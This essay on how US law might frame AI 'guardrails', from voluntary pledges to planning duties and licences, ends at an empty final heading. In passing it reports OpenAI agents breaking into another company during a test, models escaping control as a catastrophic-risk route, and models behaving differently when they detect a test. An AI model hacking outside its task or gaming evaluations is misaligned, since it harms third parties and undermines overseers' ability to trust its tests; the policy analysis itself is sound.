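# What "smart guardrails" for AI could mean in law, from voluntary commitments to prescriptive rules

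## What does "smart guardrails" mean in law?

"Smart guardrails" is a political label with no settled legal meaning. "Guardrails" has become the common American word for rules on artificial intelligence (AI), and people who add "smart" usually mean rules that prevent serious harm without holding back useful work. Which rules those are depends on the speaker. In 2025, Gounardes and Bores used the phrase "smart, responsible regulations" in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible* to describe their own New York bill, the RAISE Act, which puts binding duties on AI developers. The label could also fit a law that does much less, such as requiring a company to publish a document, or much more, such as letting an official forbid a release.

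### The phrase in use

On 14 September 2026, Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, published an open letter calling on Congress to write a national framework for AI. He wrote it after OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into another company during a security test in July. Fox 13's *Gov. Cox calls on AI framework* lists his four demands: mandatory reporting of serious safety incidents, protection for employees and outside evaluators who raise concerns, independent evaluation of systems throughout development, and a block on sales of AI chips to China. Cox wanted these as a "national floor — not a ceiling". A federal floor lets states pass stricter laws, while a ceiling displaces those laws, which lawyers call preemption.

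The same day, President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Rascon reported in *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. Trump added that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. As a legal claim, this is an argument for leaving existing law unchanged. Those powers exist, but most of them apply only after something has gone wrong, and they leave much to the discretion of whoever holds office. Londono (2026) objects to that discretion in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, and calls for guardrails on the government's power to punish AI companies.

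Two days later Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, told Reuters that Congress should pass AI safety standards by the end of the year. In the interview, which The Straits Times carried in *'I'm not a doomer'*, Warner declined to back a bipartisan Senate bill as the first step because much of it dealt with disclosure after the event. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," he said. Mandatory incident reporting is first on Cox's list. Cox and Warner both want a binding federal law, but they disagree, at least in emphasis, about what it should require companies to do.

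A speaker's party is a poor guide to what they mean by "guardrails". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes two Republicans, House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said that the companies "can self-police", and Senator Thom Tillis, who suggested that the industry write its own rules and that Congress then "codify some of them". John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, had already said that his own light-touch bill "puts guardrails in place" (Thune, 2023). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in asking instead for mandatory standards set by the government rather than the companies (ARI, 2026). CNBC found that the two political committees spending against each other over AI both back some guardrails and differ most over preemption.

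The word also appears in bills with other aims. The GUARDRAILS Act, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*, would repeal an executive order that discourages states from regulating AI, and would place no duty on any developer. The AI Guardrails Act of 2026 concerns the government's own conduct. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* describes its bans on AI-aided mass surveillance of Americans and on AI that uses lethal force without human input. Companies use "guardrails" for the software that stops a chatbot from giving certain answers. Fair Observer's *No Guardrails in the Ocean, No Safeguards for AI* calls that usage nonsense, arguing that a roadside barrier stops a solid car, whereas an AI system flows around obstacles. This objection has some force against software filters but less against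 statutes, which act on the company.

By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the main proposals. *United States* (Tam) describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary and industry-led, with binding duties coming from the states: California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks on a bipartisan Senate bill had stalled by late September. The Democrats then won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is still unclear what the new majority will do about AI.

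### Frontier models, their developers and the harms at issue

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write prose, find faults in software and, with the right tools, operate other programs. These abilities emerge from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts and acts well. The developer learns what the model can do partly by testing it afterwards, so a law needs a test of coverage that works before anyone knows the model's abilities. Many laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation such as 10^26 arithmetic operations. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, uses dollar thresholds instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would cover systems whose training costs over $100 million in computing, if the operator also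 earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

Few companies can pay for training on that scale. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Statutes call such a company a frontier developer, and many reserve their heaviest duties for the richest. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) reserves them for developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026, *Zooming In On AI*). A small firm that builds a product on another company's model does not have those duties.

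These laws address large, sudden harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. Orzechowski and colleagues list the routes that count: expert help with weapons, cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Illinois uses the same figures. Other laws deal with deepfakes, hiring decisions and children's chatbots, where the harm is more familiar and easier to count. The catastrophes that legislators write about have mostly yet to happen, and informed people differ enormously on the odds. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* quotes remarks in which the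 Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 per cent. Warner finds such talk "over the top" and worries about agents that seize a bank, a water system or a hospital.

### Four questions behind "voluntary or prescriptive"

These proposals differ in four ways: how binding the duty is, how specific it is, whether it applies before or after harm, and who checks compliance. A legislature can be strict on one and lenient on another, so the proposals can't all be placed on a single scale from company promises to detailed rules.

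A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an executive order, signed by Trump in June 2026, that invites developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day, and $20 million a day for a company that defies an emergency order. Warner has suggested a middle option, making safety standards a condition of corporate tax breaks, so that a company could ignore the standards if it were willing to pay more tax.

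How specific a measure is doesn't depend on whether it is binding. The executive order's invitation is voluntary but fairly exact, specifying a kind of model and a number of days. SB 53 is binding but leaves much open. It requires a large developer to publish and maintain a document on how it manages catastrophic risk, but the developer largely chooses its own approach. Lawyers distinguish several kinds of binding duty by how much they leave to the company. A prescriptive rule specifies which steps to take. A performance standard sets a measurable result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A management-based duty requires the company to analyse its own risks, write a plan to control them and follow it; for frontier models, people usually call that plan a safety framework. A principle, such as "take reasonable care", is general, and regulators and courts work out its meaning case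 by case. Which kind reduces accidents depends on the risk and on what the regulator knows.

Warner's objection to the Senate bill was about timing. A duty to report incidents, however binding and detailed, can still come too late to protect the first victim. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply both before and after an incident. A company would always have to be able to shut its system down, report a covered incident within 15 days, and then obey any order from the Department of Homeland Security to slow or stop the system. Liability, the duty to pay for harm, applies after the harm is done, but it also gives a company that expects to pay a reason to take care beforehand.

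Johnson would have the company check itself. Ten House members from both parties rejected that approach in a letter of 15 September, noting that OpenAI had been unaware of its own model's break-in for about a week (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). Another option is a third-party audit, which Illinois will require every year from 2028. A House bill would have the Commerce Department accredit the auditors. Government staff could also run the tests, and a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give that job to the Energy Department. Courts can check too, but only after the event and only if somebody sues. Rep. Liccardo's office doubts, in an essay, that the law can rely much on testing, because developers cannot predict or explain everything a neural network does. That is a good reason not to base a whole law on test scores,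 but it is a weaker objection to duties to report or to pay, which do not require anyone to predict the model's behaviour.

### One duty in eight legal forms

One example is the duty to test a model before release for the ability to break into computer networks. The developer typically gives the model tools and an imitation network, then records how far it gets. The clauses below are illustrations and do not come from any statute.

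| Legal form | How the duty might read | What the company must do on Monday morning | What happens if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | *We will test our models for network intrusion before release.* | Nothing that the law requires. It may run the test, postpone it or change its mind. | Bad publicity. A regulator may have a case if the company claimed to have run a test that it skipped. |
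| Disclosure duty | *Before release, a developer shall publish whether it tested for network intrusion, how, and with what result.* | Write down what it did and post it. "We ran no test" complies. | A fine for silence or a false statement, and none for the missing test. |
| Principle | *A developer shall take reasonable care that its models do not enable network intrusion.* | Decide what a careful developer would do, do it, and keep a record of the reasons. | A regulator or court judges later whether the care was reasonable, and may impose a penalty. |
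| Management-based duty | *A developer shall assess the risk of network intrusion, write a plan to control it, including tests, and follow the plan.* | Write the plan if there is none; otherwise run the tests that it names. | A penalty for having no plan or for departing from it. A feeble plan may pass. |
| Performance standard | *No developer shall release a model that succeeds in more than 1 per cent of attempts on the reference network.* | Measure the model, then retrain it or add safeguards until it meets the limit. | Release above the limit is a violation, however careful the company was. |
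| Prescriptive rule | *Before release, a developer shall run the listed test 200 times with safeguards off and keep the logs for five years.* | Run that test, that many times, in that way. | A penalty for any missing step, even if the model is harmless. |
| Licence condition | *No developer shall release a frontier model without a licence, which requires a satisfactory intrusion test.* | File the results and wait for an answer. | No licence, so any release is unlawful. The agency can also suspend a licence it has granted. |
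| Ground for damages | *A developer that releases a model without an intrusion test shall pay for losses from intrusions that the model commits.* | Nothing yet, though its insurer may insist on the test. | Nothing until someone suffers a loss and sues. Then the company may owe the full amount. |

The disclosure duty looks weak because a company can comply by admitting that it tested nothing, but its drafters are betting that few companies will want to publish that admission. SB 53 falls somewhere between the disclosure duty and the management-based duty because it requires developers to publish a document describing how they manage the risk.

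Performance standards and prescriptive rules are easy to confuse because both can contain numbers. They give different results when a company skips a required step and its model turns out harmless, or when it performs every step and its model turns out dangerous. A performance standard for AI also tends to require prescriptive detail. Suppose the limit is a 1 per cent success rate and a developer makes 200 attempts, so that a model with two successes still passes. If each attempt is independent, a model with a true success rate of 2 per cent, twice the limit, will pass nearly a quarter of the time. A meaningful limit must therefore specify how many attempts to run, with which tools and against which network, which removes much of the freedom that made a performance standard attractive.

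A licence requires a company to wait for the agency's approval before releasing its model. The other forms let a company that thinks it has complied release the model first and argue later. A power to block releases is close to a licence, but the company can release the model unless an official acts in time. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted such a power together with a duty of care, which is a principle. One bill would thus have combined a very general duty with one of the strongest sanctions available.

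The effect of damages depends largely on what the injured party has to prove. Under negligence, the ordinary law of carelessness, a hospital that lost its records to a model's intrusion would have to show that a careful developer would have run the test, and that the test would have revealed the danger and led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. The second point is hard to prove when even the developer only partly understands the system. Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove carelessness, and the developer would pay whether or not it had run the test.

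Legislatures can also combine these forms. A safe harbour protects a company from penalty or suit if it meets stated conditions. If a legislature attached one to the prescriptive rule in the table, no developer would have to run the test 200 times, but one that did would not owe damages for the intrusion, even if the test missed the weakness the model went on to exploit.

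## When do detailed rules, performance targets and planning duties each work?

Regulators of food, chemicals and buildings have used all three designs for decades, and legislators can draw on their experience while evidence about AI is thin. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) generalize from three American cases: food processing, chemical accidents and the use of toxic chemicals in factories. They argue that the choice of design depends mainly on how similar the regulated firms are and on whether the government can measure the result it wants.

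### How alike the firms are, and what the regulator can measure

To write a good prescriptive rule, a regulator has to know which step prevents the harm in nearly every firm it covers. That is feasible if the firms run similar operations and their technology changes little for years. If the firms differ, a single required device will waste money in some plants and be too weak in others. If the technology changes, the rule keeps firms using the old device and removes their reason to look for a better one.

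A performance standard requires the regulator to know less about how firms work, because each firm finds its own cheapest way to meet the target. But the regulator must be able to measure the result, or something that closely tracks it, at a reasonable cost. Carbon dioxide is easy to measure because an inspector can calculate a plant's emissions from what goes into the process, without a detector in the chimney. Where measurement is this easy, Coglianese and Lazer expect performance standards to cost less than prescriptive rules for the same benefit.

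Regulation is hard when an industry's firms are dissimilar or change fast and the government cannot measure their results. A planning duty makes sense here because each firm knows its own hazards better than any inspector does. But a firm may not want to act on that knowledge or share it, so the duty also needs enforcement.

| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ, or their technology changes quickly |
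|---|---|---|
| **The regulator can measure the result** | Performance standard or prescriptive rule | Performance standard |
| **The regulator cannot measure it at reasonable cost** | Prescriptive rule | Planning duty |

Meat is an example of the hard case. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive, and contamination varies within a single batch. The plants also differ, with some making raw ground beef and others meat-topped pizza. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore required every meat and poultry plant to write a hazard plan. The plant had to find the points in its process where it could control a hazard, set a limit at each one, and record whether it stayed within the limit. This rule is a standard example of a planning duty,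 but it also set performance targets for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*.

### Two performance standards that went wrong

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with a national code that specified the results buildings had to achieve. Outer walls, for instance, had to keep out water that could cause damp or damage, and builders could choose how. Many used smooth, plaster-like cladding with no drained gap behind it, often over untreated timber. Water got trapped behind the cladding and rotted the frames. In 2009 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that the defects affected about 42,000 homes and that repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

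The political scientist Peter May examined the case in a 2003 article on performance-based regulation and put much of the blame on weak accountability. Council inspectors, and private certifiers who competed with them for builders' business, had to decide whether an unfamiliar kind of wall would stay dry for decades. Leaks are easy to measure, but they appear only after the inspection, so a performance standard needs a result that shows up early enough for someone to act on it. The case is an imperfect test of performance standards, because New Zealand also relaxed its timber treatment requirements in the 1990s, and stricter certifiers might have caught many of the bad walls.

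A company can evade a performance standard even when regulators can measure the outcome, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. American law limited how much nitrogen oxide a car could emit, and regulators could measure it by running the car on rollers in a laboratory. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully turned on the emission controls only during that test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, and the company admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

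The regulators had measured a stand-in for pollution, and Volkswagen had found a way to improve that measure without reducing pollution. Road tests exposed the cheating because the software could not recognise them as tests. A fixed, published test for AI would carry the same risk, because a company could train its model to pass it. Some models already behave differently when they detect a test.

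### Where frontier AI falls

Coglianese and Lazer count an industry as homogeneous only if its firms are similar and its technology is stable over time. Frontier developers arguably meet the first condition, since there are few of them and their models and training methods are broadly similar. But their technology is clearly not stable, so a rule written around this year's training method could be out of date before an agency had finished consulting on it.

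Results are also hard to measure, because legislators want to prevent rare catastrophes and a clean record so far is weak evidence of success. Chemical safety has the same difficulty. Serious accidents are rare, and Coglianese and Lazer note that nobody had devised a simple laboratory test for the safe handling of chemicals. Tests of what a model can do might serve as a substitute, but nobody yet knows how closely the scores correspond to actual harm. On both counts, frontier AI belongs in the bottom right of the table, with planning duties.

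A frontier AI regulator would have perhaps a dozen plans to read, so it could examine each one before a release if it employed people who understood them. That would be impossible for chemicals, where the federal workplace rule on accidents covers more than 25,000 sites, too many for any agency to read every plan in advance. The American food agency, which is short of inspectors, checks fish processors' plans only after they are in use, while its better-funded Canadian counterpart approves them beforehand.

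Lawmakers can also apply the scheme to parts of a problem. Protecting a trained model from theft resembles data security in banks and defence firms, so a prescriptive rule might work for it, such as requiring two people to approve any copy of the model. No comparable routine exists for deciding whether a new model gives too much help to someone building a weapon. A single statute could reasonably use a detailed rule for theft and a planning duty for weapons risks.

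### The case for "leashes"

Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), object to the word "guardrail". A roadside barrier works because engineers know where the road goes, and nobody has to watch it once it is built. They argue that AI has too many uses for fixed barriers to work, and that those uses keep changing. Their example is a ban on using race as a variable in AI systems. A model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, which often correlate with race, and a blunt ban could also stop a developer from finding and correcting the discrimination.

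Their alternative is a planning duty, which they compare to a leash that leaves room to explore but needs someone holding the other end. A company would have to document what its system is for, identify how it could fail or do harm, and set up procedures to reduce those risks. It would then have to keep checking whether the procedures work and revising them. The law could also require adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and give regulators and outside auditors access to the company's records.

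For a system with a bad record, Coglianese and Crum would consider a stronger leash, such as more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results, or a requirement that the regulator approve the company's plan. They also accept a few fixed rules where the right response is obvious. For instance, a law might require a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to harm themselves.

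Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving test car that hit and killed a woman crossing a dark street in Arizona in 2018. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but did not identify her as a pedestrian. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night, which is plausible but impossible to verify. But the car already had a human overseer, who was allegedly watching television on her phone. The weakness of this kind of leash is that it depends on continuous attention, which people and companies are bad at. OpenAI, for example, was slow to notice its own model's break-in.

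Much of the argument also rests on the variety of AI uses, from cars to social media to hiring. Laws on catastrophic risk deal with a few companies and a short list of disasters, so variety matters less there. The argument from rapid change still applies, and it is probably enough to rule out a statute consisting mainly of technical specifications. Legislators seem to have reached a similar view. Under the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models, for instance, developers are expected to write a safety framework and follow it.

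### When do plans change what firms do?

Planning duties may produce only paperwork. Coglianese and Crum concede that firms can write their plans as a formality, and say that some kind of auditing is necessary to prevent this. Some of the best evidence on whether plans change what firms do comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals.

During the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that made factories review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce the risk, without setting any target or prescribing any method. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants nationwide and compared those covered by the planning laws with those that were not. The plants that had to plan cut their total releases of toxic chemicals by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process to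 use less of a chemical.

This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a national trend would have affected both groups. But states that choose to pass such laws may differ from the others in ways that also reduce pollution, and the release figures come from the plants' own reports to a federal register. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that better monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Bennear's finding on source reduction eases this concern a little, since it suggests that plants were changing how they worked as well as what they reported.

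A planning law can sometimes work even if it demands little, as in Massachusetts. Factories there had to write a plan and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but they did not have to carry it out or show it to the public. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. The figure is self-reported, and a facility could count towards it after carrying out only a few projects. Still, the result is plausible because factories save money by wasting less of an expensive chemical.

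Coglianese and Lazer generalise from this with a simple model. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's net gain from carrying out the plan. The firm learns *M* only by planning, so beforehand it has to rely on an expected value, *E(M)*. It will plan without being told to if *E(M)* is greater than *C*, and it will carry out the plan without being told to if *M* turns out to be greater than zero. The law then has to supply whichever incentive is missing:

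- If *E(M)* is greater than *C* and *M* is positive, the firm will do both, and a voluntary scheme is enough.
- If *E(M)* is less than *C* but *M* is positive, the law needs to require only the plan. Massachusetts relied on this.
- If *E(M)* is greater than *C* but *M* is negative, the firm will plan and then stop, so the law has to require it to follow through.
- If *E(M)* is less than *C* and *M* is negative, the law has to require both steps. Coglianese and Lazer think this is the most common situation, and they put food safety here.

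A duty to make the improvements that planning reveals can discourage firms from planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator will force the firm to make any improvement it discovers, and there is also a 10 per cent chance that it will discover one that costs it $2 million. The expected value falls to minus $100,000, even before the cost of planning, so the firm is better off not planning. If the law requires it to plan anyway, it has a reason to look in the wrong places or hide what it finds.

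Frontier developers have a commercial incentive to carry out some safety plans but not others. A plan to prevent theft of a company's model protects its most valuable asset, so the company will probably carry out much of it unprompted. It is less likely to do so with a plan that would delay a profitable release. A law that binds developers to their own plans, as California's does, gives them a reason to promise little about delays, unless someone else can judge whether the plans are adequate.

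Food regulators tried to provide that judgement, with mixed success. The food agency visited each fish processor only once a year and examined a single product line. The line was not running on about half of those visits, so the inspector could only read the records. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply with it. Meat plants had government inspectors on site continuously, but those inspectors lacked the training in microbiology to judge whether a plant's plan was any good. They could tell only whether the plant was following it. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review all the plans they were responsible for.

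A firm also gains little by listing a hazard that no inspector would have found, especially one that is expensive to fix. Yet such hazards are the main reason to rely on the firm's knowledge. Coglianese and Lazer mention penalties for false data, protection for whistleblowers and independent measurements as ways to make planning more transparent. Coglianese and Crum do cite a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett as evidence that foodborne illness fell after food planning requirements came in. But the record suggests that plans change conduct mainly where the firm gains, or where a competent outsider can check both the plan's reasoning and whether the firm carries it out.

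The wording of the duty affects how well an outsider can do this. Massachusetts asked only for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, which gives an inspector little to hold a firm to. The federal rule on accidental chemical releases instead lists eight matters that operating procedures must cover, from first start-up to emergency shutdown. But if a regulator adds enough such detail, the planning duty becomes a prescriptive rule and loses the flexibility that justified it. The food agency compromised by combining a general binding rule with detailed guidance, which firms could depart from if they justified their own method scientifically.

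### Principles now, more rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines how specific the requirements on frontier developers should be. One of its examples of a principle is that AI systems should be "safe and secure". An example of a rule is that developers must refine their models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that relies on people's ratings of a model's answers. The rule is clear to the company and easy to enforce, but it would have written one technique into law when developers were already experimenting with alternatives, such as feedback from other models.

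They recommend that legislators start mostly with principles, have regulators and outside bodies closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build regulators' expertise. As knowledge improves, the law should probably move towards rules. In the meantime, the right level of detail can differ between requirements, so they assess nine safety practices separately, including tests for dangerous capabilities, security for the trained model, the reporting of vulnerabilities and the labelling of AI-generated material. They say some requirements could already be rules.

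Their reasoning suggests that a detailed rule is safest where people already agree on good practice and an inspector can easily check compliance. A deadline for passing on a reported vulnerability meets both conditions, and so do some basic security measures. A rule for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release would meet neither, so for now a statute may be able to require little more than that developers assess and reduce severe risks. If several developers later settle on the same test and it proves reliable, the regulator can put that test into guidance and eventually into a binding rule.

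Schuett and colleagues state the assumptions behind this advice and accept that anyone who rejects them may prefer more rules from the start. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have different incentives from the public. They also assume that developers can cope with legal uncertainty, which seems reasonable for companies with large legal departments, though a smaller developer might disagree.

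Schuett and colleagues grant that regulators have limited expertise and information, but think they are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is the assumption most open to doubt. Meat inspectors, for example, could check a plant's routine but not the quality of its plan. An AI agency in that position would have to take the developer's word for what "safe and secure" means. A crude rule it could enforce might then protect the public better than a principle it couldn't apply. So the case for starting with principles depends heavily on hiring staff who can judge companies' practices, which legislatures often leave until later.

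### What happens after a breach

A regulator also has to decide how forcefully to respond when a company breaks the law. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that it should start gently and escalate only if the company does not cooperate. The regulator first tries advice and persuasion. If that fails, it sends a formal warning, then seeks civil and later criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator returns to gentler measures. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should be resolved at the bottom, through advice and persuasion.

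The idea comes partly from the theory of repeated games. When two parties deal with each other repeatedly, and each expects the other to return cooperation and punish cheating, both usually do better by cooperating. Persuasion works in such a relationship because the company knows that punishment could follow. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) treats responsive regulation as a flexible style of enforcement, separate from strictly legalistic and purely cooperative styles. Coglianese and Crum's proposal to put a stronger leash on a system with a bad record follows much the same logic.

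Escalating from advice to penalties suits planning duties, because a first plan is often poor for innocent reasons and the company would learn more from advice than from a fine. It works badly for catastrophic harm if the regulator waits for the harm before taking the first step. For frontier AI, the regulator would have to respond to smaller failures, such as a skipped test, a late report or a safeguard that the company promised but never built. Frontier developers release models often enough to give a regulator many chances to do this.

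The severe sanctions also have to be believable. A government that depends on a company's models for its own work may hesitate to shut them down, and the company will know it. Some laws do not provide the most severe sanctions. California's SB 53, for example, allows civil penalties but creates no licence that the state could suspend.

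## What have voluntary commitments achieved?

Companies have kept many of the AI promises they have made to governments since 2023, especially those that were easy to keep and visible to the public. About a dozen developers have written a safety framework, and most did so before any law required it. Their record on protecting models from theft is much weaker. In February 2026, Anthropic also withdrew its best-known promise, which was to stop work if it could not make its models safe enough.

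### The promises of 2023, 2024 and 2026

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to put their models through adversarial testing, or red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments were to label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that the White House set up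 no way to monitor compliance.

The commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 were narrower and more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, but it chose the thresholds itself. Anthropic had already published such a framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund.

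President Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the one-page text. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator would each check that these controls worked. An independent board committee would receive both sets of reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

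Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both comply while checking very different things. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that second date. It is therefore too early to judge whether they will comply.

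### How companies scored on the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, the companies had promised to "advance privacy" without saying how much they would do.

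OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. The average was 53 per cent. Apple scored lowest, at 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with 11 scoring zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results, but the individual scores fit the lower figure. The second-lowest average, 34 per cent, was for rewarding outsiders who find flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

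A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some of the 11 companies also train few models of their own, so the promise was a poor fit for them. But for each of the three security criteria, at least one company published evidence of meeting it, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

Some of the high scores are also misleading. The average for labelling AI-generated material was 92 per cent, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. Among the eight that do, the average was 84 per cent. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies have a commercial reason to publish that anyway.

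The scores do not measure how much the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, although both had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the companies would have done some of what looks like compliance without signing anything. An earlier review by Melissa Heikkilä for MIT Technology Review relied on answers from six of the first seven companies. She found progress on red-teaming and labelling but less on sharing information and public reporting, which broadly matches the later scores.

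### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of model ability and the safeguards each level would require. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

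| | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **If safeguards are not ready** | Pause, with an exception if competitors went ahead without similar safeguards | No promise to pause |
| **Protection against theft by governments** | Anthropic's own commitment, for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| **AI that speeds up AI research** | A written case that the risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | No promise of such a case, and a higher threshold: a model that doubles the pace of AI progress |
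| **Public reporting** | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company |

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, they would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" (quoted in Futurism). Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

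This second problem was already visible. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with the higher one. But Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging its work, so it did some of the analysis without being obliged to.

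Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came round to much of it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise that the company would escape by invoking its exception for competitors. They also value the new risk reports, because a model can be dangerous inside a company before any customer uses it. But they concede that a company that breaks a well-known pledge attracts more scrutiny than one that publishes a worrying report and carries on. Even a conditional promise to pause discouraged recklessness. Anthropic had also promised, by signing the Seoul commitments, not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds, and the new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise.

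The blogger Zvi, who criticizes the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts among the old policy's successes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own frameworks and that California and New York put the idea into law. This influence may be the most lasting effect of any voluntary commitment so far.

### Companies did pause in 2026

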